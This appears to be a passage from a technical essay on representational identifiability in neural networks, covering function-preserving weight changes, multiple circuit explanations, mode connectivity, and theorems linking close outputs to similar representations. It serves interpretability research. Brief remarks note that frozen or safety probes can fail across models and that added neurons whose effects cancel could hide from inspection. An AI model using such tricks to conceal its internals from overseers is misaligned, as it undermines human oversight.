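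Noise in the weights acts on each layer separately. If the two matrices have random errors E1 and E2, the output becomes

(W2 + E2)(W1 + E1)x = W2W1x + W2E1x + E2h + E2E1x.

The term W2E1x grows with the size of W2, and the term E2h grows with the size of the hidden vector. The last term has the same expected size for every solution. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is therefore a constant plus a multiple of the combined size of the hidden vectors and W2. Minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this combined size, so only they are as robust as possible to noise in the weights.

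In the example with two inputs, the sum for the original network is 2 + 2 = 4. After the change by Q, the hidden vectors contribute 1 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 1.82 and the second layer contributes 1 + 81 + 100 = 182, for a total of about 184. If every weight has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical output error rises from about 0.02 to about 0.14. The two new hidden vectors differ by only 0.1 in each entry, so the second layer needs weights of -9 and 10 to separate them, and those weights also magnify any error in the hidden vectors.

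Part of the increase to 184 comes from the scale of the hidden vectors rather than their angle. If we multiply the hidden vectors by √10 and divide the second layer by √10, the sum drops to 18.2 + 18.2 = 36.4 with the same cosine of 0.99. For these two inputs and outputs, hidden vectors with a cosine of c have a sum of at least 4/√(1 - c²). With a cosine of 0.5, the sum can be as low as about 4.6, only 15 percent above the minimum, so the similarity matrix is fixed only at the exact minimum. Noise in the weights therefore strongly penalizes nearly parallel hidden vectors, but it makes little difference whether two vectors are 90 or 60 degrees apart.

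If Q is orthogonal, as it is for a rotation, neither layer changes in size and the sum stays at 4. So a frozen probe can fail even on a network that is as robust to noise in its weights as its function permits.

### Elephants in a ReLU network

Braun and colleagues then trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They started from small weights, which tends to produce representations that reflect the task, and the similarity matrix grouped images by digit. Next, they optimized the weights until the 1,024 × 1,024 table of hidden activations for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted digit had to stay the same for every image in the training set.

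The constraint covered only the predicted digits on training images, not the logits or probabilities behind them. The elephants are good evidence that correct labels constrain a hidden layer very little. They don't contradict the identifiability theorems, which assume that behavior matches much more strictly.

In separate experiments, Braun and colleagues used changes that preserve the function exactly. The simplest adds a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. Another duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, so their combined effect is the same as the original's. The third is ordinary rescaling. With these changes, they turned a network whose similarity matrix reflected the digits into one whose matrix did not.

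Adding neurons is an especially effective way to change a hidden representation without changing the output. Suppose two inputs have the hidden vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose cosine is 0.6, and we add a neuron that doesn't affect the output. If its activation is 10 on both inputs, the cosine rises to 0.96. If its activation is 10 on the first input and zero on the second, the cosine falls to 0.18.

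Braun and colleagues applied these changes to eight trained networks and measured the test error under noise. They also tested a fourth change, which alters input weights in directions that never occur in the training images, such as pixels that are black in every image. This change preserves the outputs on the training data but not on every possible input, and it was the only one that made the networks more sensitive to noise in the inputs. When the noise was in the weights, the fourth change did no harm, but the other three made the test error rise faster as the noise increased. An added neuron does harm because noise makes its outgoing weights nonzero, which lets its activation reach the output. Duplicated neurons did less harm because the errors of the copies partly average out. At almost zero noise, none of the changes raised the test error, so an ordinary evaluation wouldn't have revealed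 them.

### What doesn't carry over to large trained models

The complete list of solutions exists only for two linear layers. Braun and colleagues say a full description is out of reach even for general two-layer nonlinear networks. In a transformer, the value and output matrices of an attention head are the closest match to the two-layer linear case, and they also allow any invertible Q. The exact symmetry of the residual stream allows only rotations, which preserve angles and so can't bring two perpendicular vectors to within 6 degrees of each other.

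The amount of freedom also depends on the number of inputs. Both elephants come from settings with as many hidden units as pictured inputs. The linear task also has as many input dimensions as items, so each item's hidden vector can be chosen separately. If we added a 17th item to that task, its input would be a linear combination of the first 16, so their hidden vectors would determine its own. A language model processes far more distinct inputs than it has dimensions in any layer. There is no comparable formula for the freedom that remains in a nonlinear model, but there is no reason to expect that its representations can be chosen one input at a time.

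The analysis also doesn't address which of the possible solutions training would find, and all the strange examples were built on purpose. Many training methods penalize large weights, and in the linear network such a penalty selects the minimum weight-norm solutions, which all have the same similarity matrix. Storing weights at low precision adds small errors, which should also favor robust solutions. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressures like these may explain why separate networks, and even brains, often have similar representations.

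Someone could still add neurons on purpose to a model of any size. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero is easy to find by inspection, but someone trying to hide the added neurons could use several whose effects cancel.

### Several explanations for one network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm that a network carries out, but even a single network with fixed weights can have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations of networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example is a network that computes XOR perfectly, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

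They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85. They then looked for ways to label every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. A circuit had 536 such labelings on average, so this one small network had more than 45,000 explanations.

The same neuron can be labeled in more than one way. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has an activation of 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when exactly one is on, and 2 when both are on. It is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5. The labels of later neurons have to fit this choice, which rules out some combinations but leaves many.

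Researchers can also start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test a proposed match, they copy the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate result from a run on one input into a run on another, and check that the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements within the same network.

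As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labeled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found many more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

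These counts are less dramatic than they look, partly because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations, even if a person would describe them in the same words. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so very few activations can contradict a wrong label. The counts fell as tasks were added, which suggests that richer behavior rules out some explanations. But in the larger comparisons the search covered only the sparser circuits, so the true totals are higher. The problem also appeared in a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

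Unlike the elephants, these explanations leave the activations unchanged, so a frozen probe on the XOR network gives the same readings whichever explanation someone prefers. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts and helps control behavior. That seems right for a misuse probe, which only has to make correct predictions. It's less comforting for someone who wants to certify that a model does *not* use some mechanism, because a mechanism missing from one valid explanation may appear in another.

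### When two explanations count as the same

If many of these explanations differ only trivially, we need a rule for when to treat them as one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares the full sets of networks that implement each interpretation, so it doesn't matter that each has many implementations.

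Nobody can list all the implementations, so one method samples some. It starts from a model and a known circuit for some task, and changes components outside the circuit to create variants that should have the same interpretation. To compare two models, it takes a variant of the first and checks whether its representations are closer to those of another variant of the first or to those of a variant of the second. Closeness is measured by how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into the other. If the two models share an interpretation, the second model's variant should be closer about half of the time, and the score, called congruity, is near 1. If a model's own variants are always closer, the score is 0.

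They tested this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. So in this case, the algorithms of networks with nearly the same accuracy could be identified from their representations, at least when the comparison involved many variants of each.

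Sun and Toneva also compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. For example, GPT-2's general next-word prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its method for identifying parts of speech, and it's unclear what it would mean for two algorithms to be half shared.

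These results treat representations as evidence about the algorithm, but they don't contradict the elephants. Sun and Toneva prove bounds in both directions between the similarity of representations and the equivalence of interpretations, but the bounds depend on an assumption that the elephants violate. Each layer's representation must be approximately a linear function of the model's output, and the output approximately a linear function of the representation. An added neuron unrelated to the output breaks the first requirement. The linear maps also can't lengthen any vector, which rules out accurate readouts with weights like the -9 and 10 in the two-input example. For such networks, the error terms are so large that the bounds are nearly uninformative. The bounds also weaken when very different networks can implement the same interpretation, which is common if the interpretation leaves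 out most of the detail.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Cryptography has an extreme version of the idea that a function doesn't reveal how a program computes it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, define an indistinguishability obfuscator as a randomized procedure that rewrites a circuit of logic gates without changing its function. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell from the rewritten circuit which one was the original, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. A slow way to do this is to list all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and output the first one that computes the function, which is the same for both originals. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) gives an efficient construction, meaning that its running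 time grows only polynomially. A neural network that uses finite-precision numbers is also a logic circuit, so in principle someone could rewrite it so that no efficient algorithm could recover any internal detail that differs between equal-sized networks that compute the same function. But rewriting can't always hide everything, because Barak and colleagues constructed functions for which every efficient program reveals information that no efficient algorithm could learn from the inputs and outputs alone. According to Vitalik's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), the standard constructions would in practice take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe, and a much faster design based on less tested assumptions is still infeasible.

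## The view that training leads networks to shared representations

Braun and colleagues deliberately built their elephant networks, which nobody would expect ordinary training to produce. If training reaches only a small part of the set of representations compatible with a given behavior, trained networks that behave alike may also represent their inputs alike.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether separately trained networks learn the same representations. They trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, starting from different random weights. All four reached between 58.6 and 58.9 percent accuracy. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, the best of these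 correlations were close to 1 and the worst were only about 0.3, so some units had a near-perfect counterpart and others had no close one. The networks matched better when the researchers compared groups of units. Different networks often used different units to cover the same small subspace, and Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for human faces where another uses five.

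### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much bolder version of this view, that neural networks are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when their training data and objectives differ. The "model of reality" here is a model of the joint distribution of the events that generate the data. For example, a photograph of an apple on a table and a sentence describing it are both partial records of one scene. A network trained only on images and a network trained only on text can each learn which things tend to occur together, and the hypothesis is that their representations become more alike as they get better at this. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

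Huh and colleagues' hypothesis goes further than the "Anna Karenina" idea by adding that the shared representation reflects the structure of the world. They also accept that networks with different kinds of input may never converge completely, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its color.

Huh and colleagues count two representations as alike, or "aligned", if their kernels are similar. The kernel of a representation f is K(x_i, x_j) = ⟨f(x_i), f(x_j)⟩, the similarity matrix used in earlier sections. Rotating a representation doesn't change its kernel, so a probe trained on one network and then frozen may fail on another even if the hypothesis is completely right.

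Huh and colleagues report that more capable models have more similar kernels. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) dispute this evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that the usual similarity scores rise with network size even for unrelated representations.

Researchers also disagree about what the networks are supposed to converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, in which models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data, from a stronger one, in which they recover the structure of reality itself. It objects that the stronger reading needs a criterion for what a representation is about, because vectors can also correlate by accident. The modest reading would be enough for tools that read activations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is no consensus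 on what the common representation is. It adds that model capacity alone is unlikely to explain the alignment, because a representation also depends on the input data.

### Why training might narrow the choice

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that each task and each training example adds a constraint, so fewer representations can support many tasks than a few. In the earlier example, a linear network that had to output only the first of two input entries could keep the second entry in its hidden layer or drop it. If the network must output both entries, it has to keep both, though it can still store them in any invertible mixture. The extra task determines what information the hidden layer holds, but not the angles and distances between its vectors.

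Another reason to expect shared representations is that larger networks can represent more functions. Two small networks may both be unable to reach the best solution and end up with different approximations to it, while two large networks can both reach it. This argument assumes that there is a single best solution. It also supports convergence in functions better than convergence in hidden vectors, because a larger network has more spare units and therefore more ways to compute the same function.

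Finally, training tends to find simple solutions among those that fit the data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models. Of the reasons for convergence, this one applies most directly to hidden vectors. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, keeping the weights as small as possible was enough to determine the similarity matrix without adding any tasks. The hypothesis seems to depend mainly on this preference for simplicity, because networks could solve many tasks and learn the best function while their hidden layers still had arbitrary similarity matrices.

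### Averaging the weights of two networks

If two training runs reach the same solution apart from symmetries, we should be able to undo the symmetries and find similar weights. Researchers usually test something weaker, which is whether the average of the two sets of weights still works. Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two trained networks, and let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss barrier is the largest value, for any λ between 0 and 1, of

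L(λθ_A + (1 - λ)θ_B) - λL(θ_A) - (1 - λ)L(θ_B).

The loss barrier measures how far the loss rises along the straight line between two networks' weights, compared with the losses at the ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

The two-unit network for f(x) = x shows why the symmetries matter. Its incoming weights are 1 and -1, and so are its output weights. If we swap the units, both pairs become -1 and 1. Averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the output is always 0. Both versions compute the same function, but at x = 3 the squared error rises from 0 at either version to 9 at their average. This barrier disappears once we undo the swap.

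Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, aligned separately trained transformers by rotating one network's whole residual stream, reordering its feed-forward units, and matching its attention heads to those of the other. These changes preserve the network's function, so any drop in the loss barrier between the two networks comes from better alignment and not from training the network further.

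They compared several ways to choose the changes. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. Weight matching needs no data and brings the two sets of weights as close as it can. Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching and adjusts the alignment by gradient descent to reduce the loss of mixtures near the midpoint. The image models had six layers and a residual stream of 256 entries, and classified small images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The language models were small versions of GPT-2 with six layers and a residual stream of 512 entries, trained on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

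| Alignment | Barrier, CIFAR-10 | Barrier, CIFAR-100 | Barrier, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream reordered but not rotated | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, a barrier of 0.41 means that the averaged language model typically gives the correct next token about two thirds of the probability that the original models give it. Without alignment, the averaged model typically gives it a little over 1 percent of that probability.

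Theus and colleagues found that the angles of the rotations chosen by weight matching were spread almost evenly around the full circle, and that learned matching then changed most of them by less than 45 degrees. The residual streams of two training runs therefore seem to have unrelated orientations. A probe trained on one of these image models and then frozen would probably fail on the other, even though the barrier between the models is zero after alignment.

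### Larger models

Tran and colleagues tested bigger datasets and 12-layer models, and also aligned the matrices inside each attention head. They started from a trained transformer, reset some of its weights to random values, and retrained only those. They repeated this with different random seeds, aligned the resulting models, and averaged them. The image models in the table are vision transformers, and the language models are versions of GPT-2.

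| Part reset and retrained | Accuracy of average, ImageNet | Loss of average, WikiText-103 | Loss of average, One Billion Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 84.2% | 3.73 | 1.01 |
| First attention and feed-forward layers | 82.2% | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| All attention layers | 70.7% | 3.75 | 1.05 |
| Whole transformer | 29.8% | 5.18 | 4.18 |

When the whole transformer was retrained on ImageNet, the two resulting networks each had an accuracy of about 85 percent, but averaging their weights destroyed most of what they had learned. Whole-model connectivity appeared only on small datasets. The good results for single layers are weaker evidence of convergence than they look, because both networks have the same frozen weights, which constrain the retrained layer to the same coordinates.

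The failures don't prove that large models converge to different solutions either. Tran and colleagues point out that there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one, even with a complete list of symmetries, which doesn't yet exist for deep models. As they describe it, their procedure also doesn't rotate the residual stream, a step that made a large difference for Theus and colleagues. But Theus and colleagues tested only small models, so a zero barrier between separately trained large language models is still a conjecture.

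### What a barrier reveals about activations

A barrier measures only loss, and networks with the same loss can have very different activations. One example is the earlier two-unit network with an unused third unit, ReLU(1000x), and a copy whose unused unit is ReLU(-1000x). Every mixture of their weights computes f(x) = x, so the barrier is zero, but at x = 3 their hidden vectors are (3, 0, 3000) and (3, 0, 0).

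A high barrier is equally unreliable evidence that two networks have different activations. The swapped two-unit networks had a barrier of 9 at x = 3, but their hidden vectors differed only in the order of the entries.

Low barriers count against the view that each training run finds its own isolated solution. For the small image models, the weights from two runs could be averaged without loss after a rotation and some reordering, which would be very unlikely if the networks worked in unrelated ways. But to find out whether a probe from one network works on the other, we would have to apply the same rotation to the probe and test it.

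### Traces of the training algorithm

Separate runs usually share a training algorithm as well as a dataset. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with AdamW and the newer Muon algorithm. They compared the singular values of the weight matrices, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. AdamW produced some unusually large singular values, while Muon's were more concentrated.

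Rotating the residual stream and reordering the feed-forward units don't change these singular values, so neither can turn an AdamW solution into a Muon one. Zhang and colleagues found curved paths of low loss between the two kinds of model, along which the singular values changed gradually. They also constructed a small ReLU problem in which the two algorithms reach separate sets of perfect solutions, and every path between the sets passes through higher loss. These comparisons are of weights rather than activations, but they suggest the solutions training favors depend on the training algorithm.

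### Traces of earlier training

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether the effects of different early training persist after networks finish with the same training. Each pair of networks started from identical weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same 50,000 images of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

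Mutlu measured how similar the networks were with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two centered similarity matrices. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the matrices match up to overall scale. The difference score is 1 minus the CKA averaged over two hidden layers, so CKA values of 0.90 and 0.82 would give a score of 0.14. Rotating or reordering the units doesn't affect the score, but rescaling individual units can.

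A pair counted as matched if both networks were at least 97 percent accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of the 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 training updates. Their difference scores still averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. In a separate run of five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 updates, so the difference remained even after much longer shared training.

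The two networks in each pair had similar accuracy but gave different answers more often than their accuracies suggest. After 10,000 updates, their average error rates were about 1.40 and 1.52 percent, and they disagreed on 2.74 percent of the images. They would have disagreed on 2.92 percent if they had never been wrong on the same image, so they made nearly all their mistakes on different images. The result therefore doesn't measure how much freedom remains in the internal representations when two networks give the same answers.

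A refitted probe could still read the digits about equally well from both networks. With 500 labeled examples of each digit, the average difference in accuracy between the probes was 0.09 percentage points. With 50 examples of each, it was 0.58 points, which suggests that one arrangement was slightly easier to learn from.

Two more experiments help narrow down the cause. In one, both networks saw all ten digits from the start, but they saw the upright and rotated images in different orders. The average score was 0.162 when the pairs matched, so the effect doesn't require learning the digits in separate groups. The other experiment replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. After 50,000 updates the score was 0.115, compared with 0.155 for ReLU at the same learning rate. The score fell in all five pairs, which is suggestive, but five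 pairs are too few to establish the cause. A ReLU unit that is inactive on an input gets no training signal from it, which may help preserve old differences.

Mutlu used small networks and an easy task. The study also had no control pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the individual images in a different sequence. Such pairs might end up just as different, so the differences may not be due to task order specifically.

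### What makes recurrent networks more or less alike

Huang and Rajan (2026) varied training conditions more systematically in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, each on one of four tasks: storing bits, comparing two values across a delay, generating sine waves, or tracking a position from movements. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden vector from each step to the next. The hidden vector at step t is h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b), where x_t is the current input. Training stopped soon after a network reached a fixed error threshold for its task, so the networks in each comparison had similar scores.

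They then measured how much the networks differed in their hidden vectors, weights and behavior. They compared how the hidden vectors evolve over time, rather than their exact geometry. They measured distances between the weights after allowing for reordered units, and tested behavior on sequences twice as long as those in training.

| What they increased | Hidden dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer sequences |
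|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network width | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Pressure toward sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning here means how much a network changes its initial random features during training, rather than only learning to combine them. Huang and Rajan made the tasks more complex by adding inputs and outputs, lengthening the delay, or adding objectives.

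Harder tasks, larger networks and a push toward simpler weights all made hidden dynamics more similar, which fits the three reasons that Huh and colleagues give. Widening a network usually makes it rely more on its initial random features, so Huang and Rajan adjusted the training to hold feature learning constant. Without that adjustment, wider networks might not become more alike.

In two cases, the networks' weights became less alike while their dynamics became more alike. Huang and Rajan argue that this happens because harder tasks make networks learn more new features, which moves their weights further from their random starting points and from each other. The distance between two networks' weights is therefore a poor guide to how similarly they work.

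More feature learning also made the networks' behavior diverge on the longer sequences, possibly because they fitted the training task too closely. Similar hidden dynamics on familiar inputs are therefore only weak evidence that two networks will behave alike on unfamiliar ones.

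## Whether nearly equal outputs imply similar representations

Most of the trained networks in the previous section agreed only in their scores. A theorem shows that if two networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and there are enough labels, their last-layer representations are linearly equivalent. Separately trained networks never match exactly, so the theorem matters in practice only if a similar result holds for networks that nearly match. Whether one does depends on how we measure the difference between their outputs.

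### Equal probabilities and the last layer

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) consider models that turn an input x into a vector f(x) with M entries and each possible label y into a vector g(y). The logit of y is the inner product f(x)·g(y). In a language model, x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, f(x) is the vector that the last matrix multiplies, and the vectors g(y) are the rows of that matrix.

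Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. The proof then takes four steps.

1. For any labels a and b, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves exp(f(x)·(g(a) - g(b))) = exp(f′(x)·(g′(a) - g′(b))).
2. Taking logarithms gives f(x)·(g(a) - g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) - g′(b)), which is linear in both representations.
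3. We write this equation for M different pairs of labels. With the differences g(a) - g(b) as the columns of a matrix L, and those of the second model as the columns of L′, the equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If L and L′ are invertible, then f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The matrix is the same for every input, so the two representations are linearly equivalent.

For example, suppose the first model's label vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second model's are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). At an input where f = (1, 3), the first model's logits are 0, 1 and 3. The second model produces the same logits only if 2f′₁ = 1 and f′₁ + f′₂ = 3, so f′ must be (0.5, 2.5).

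The assumption that M suitable pairs exist is called the diversity condition, and it requires at least M + 1 labels. Language models have more than enough labels. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 entries in its last layer. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 entries in its last layer fails the condition, because ten label vectors have at most nine independent differences. At least 503 independent directions of the last layer therefore have no effect on the probabilities, and the representation's components along them can't be inferred from the probabilities.

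For many transformers, the linear map must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If both models end in RMSNorm and we merge its gains into the last matrix, every vector f(x) has practically the same length in both models. A linear map that preserves the length of enough different vectors preserves all lengths and angles.

### Why the theorem stops at the last layer

The second step of the proof works only because the logits are a linear function of the representation. With a nonlinear layer between the representation and the logits, equal probabilities no longer give linear equations. The neurons that Braun and colleagues added to their networks show how much an earlier layer can change while the function stays the same.

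Roeder and colleagues compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last-layer representations were much closer to linearly equivalent than those from three earlier layers. The four models output different probabilities, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, and the result is only a hint that some approximate version holds for real models. In a smaller experiment on images, linear similarity between training runs also rose with the amount of data and the number of hidden units.

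*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to earlier layers if the later layers roughly preserve distances. Suppose the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two models with the same outputs then have earlier representations that match after a rotation, reflection or shift, up to an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This square root is zero when L is zero but rises quickly, to 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1.

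An added neuron with zero outgoing weight violates the condition, because it changes the hidden vector without changing the output. Nelson and colleagues say the condition is hard to test, though several common training techniques push networks toward it. I doubt the later layers of a language model come close to satisfying it. Many texts with different meanings have nearly the same likely next tokens, so those layers probably greatly shrink the distances between some of their representations.

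They also measured how well simple maps align two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The best linear map left an average error of 13.1 percent of the diameter of the set of representations, and the best rotation with rescaling left 15.0 percent. They call the linear alignment excellent, but reordering the units alone brought the error down to 21.9 percent, so 13.1 percent falls short of a near-perfect match.

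### Five labels on a pentagon

The exact theorem does not extend to models whose probabilities are only nearly equal, at least when the difference is measured by KL divergence. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their last-layer representations stay far from linearly equivalent. Their construction rearranges the labels, and a version with five labels is easy to check by hand.

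Suppose an image classifier has two-dimensional representations in its last layer and the labels cat, dog, truck, ship and plane, numbered 0 to 4. The vector for label i has length r and points at an angle of 72i degrees, so the five label vectors form a regular pentagon. The classifier represents every image of class i by the unit vector at the same angle. A second classifier doubles the angles of both the label vectors and the image representations.

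| Class | Angle in the first model | Angle in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 0° |
| Dog | 72° | 144° |
| Truck | 144° | 288° |
| Ship | 216° | 72° |
| Plane | 288° | 216° |

Each logit is r times the cosine of the angle between the image and the label. For a cat image, both models compute a logit of r for cat. The first model computes 0.309r for dog and plane and -0.809r for truck and ship, and the second model swaps these two values. The other classes follow the same pattern.

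At r = 10, both models give the cat's correct label a probability of 0.998. The first model gives dog and plane a probability of about 0.001 each, and truck and ship about 0.000000014 each. The second model swaps the probabilities of these two pairs. If a is the larger of the two small probabilities and b the smaller, the KL divergence is 2(a - b) log(a/b). The logarithm is 1.118r, so the divergence is about 2 × 0.000996 × 11.18 = 0.022. At r = 20, a falls to about one in a million and the divergence to 0.000045.

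The representations don't depend on r. If each class has equally many images, a linear map can't predict any of one model's representation from the other's. For example, the first entries are cos(72i°) and cos(144i°), and their products add up to zero over the five classes. The same is true for the other three pairs of entries, so the best linear prediction is the zero vector for every image.

This difference affects linear probes for "animal". In the first model, cat and dog are neighbors on the circle, so a straight line separates them from the three vehicles. In the second model, ship sits between cat and dog, so no straight line can separate the animals from the vehicles. Even a linear probe refitted on the second model gets at least one of the five classes wrong, which limits its accuracy to 80 percent. A nonlinear probe could still be perfect, because the five classes remain at five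 different points.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of this kind. As they increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, a score that is 1 for linearly equivalent representations and 0 for linearly unrelated ones, never exceeded 0.001.

The same construction shows that when each training input has a single correct label, two models can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have unrelated representations. So a very low loss doesn't by itself ensure that two training runs produce similar representations.

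### Does this happen in trained networks?

Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with two entries in the last layer so that they could plot it. Images of each class formed a cluster. Some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbors in every run, but others had different neighbors from run to run. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. These two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

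This is weaker evidence than its resemblance to the pentagon makes it seem. The two runs had similar scores, but their probabilities were far from equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.13. The layer also had only two entries to represent ten classes. A layer with more entries can place many clusters at about equal distances, which leaves fewer arbitrary choices about which classes are neighbors.

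In a second experiment, they trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane. Wider networks had more similar log-probabilities and representations, and varied less from run to run. Training therefore seems to avoid many of the solutions that a small KL divergence permits. Ordinary classifier training in effect minimizes a KL divergence from the data, so the loss alone can't explain why training avoids those solutions.

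### Logit distance

The theorem holds under a different measure of closeness, the squared logit distance. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) first shift each model's logits to average zero for every input, because adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output. They then sum the squared differences between the two models' logits and average this sum over inputs.

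In the pentagon example, four of the five logits differ by 1.118r. The squared logit distance is therefore 4 × 1.25r² = 5r², or 500 at r = 10 and 2,000 at r = 20. As r increases, this distance grows while the KL divergence shrinks, because the two models' logits differ on the unlikely labels, which have little effect on KL divergence but count as much as any other label in logit distance.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that, if d² is the squared logit distance,

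mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 - d² / (Mμ).

Here μ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along the M independent directions in which they vary. In the pentagon example, M is 2 and μ is 1.25r², so the bound is 1 - 5r²/2.5r² = -1, which guarantees nothing. This is consistent with the true correlation, which is zero. At r = 10, the bound would guarantee a correlation of at least 0.9 only if the squared logit distance were 25 or less, but the actual distance is 500.

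A similar guarantee holds for probes. Suppose a linear probe followed by a softmax reads a concept perfectly from the first model. A probe refitted to the second model then has an error, measured as a KL divergence, of at most d²/2 times a factor that depends on the concept. If we write the probe's weights as a combination of the label vectors, this factor grows with the square of the coefficients.

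The guarantee is therefore strongest for concepts that strongly affect the logits. Suppose the label vectors have entries of around 10 in one coordinate and 0.01 in another. A probe for the second coordinate needs coefficients about 1,000 times as large, so its guarantee is a million times weaker. A safety probe may well target a concept with a weak guarantee, since a model can represent a fact about a request even if that fact barely affects the next token.

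### How little a small KL divergence guarantees

A small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence, because d² is at least twice the divergence. The reverse holds only if no label has a very small probability. If both models give every label a probability of at least τ on every input, with τ below 1/3, Nielsen and colleagues show that

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

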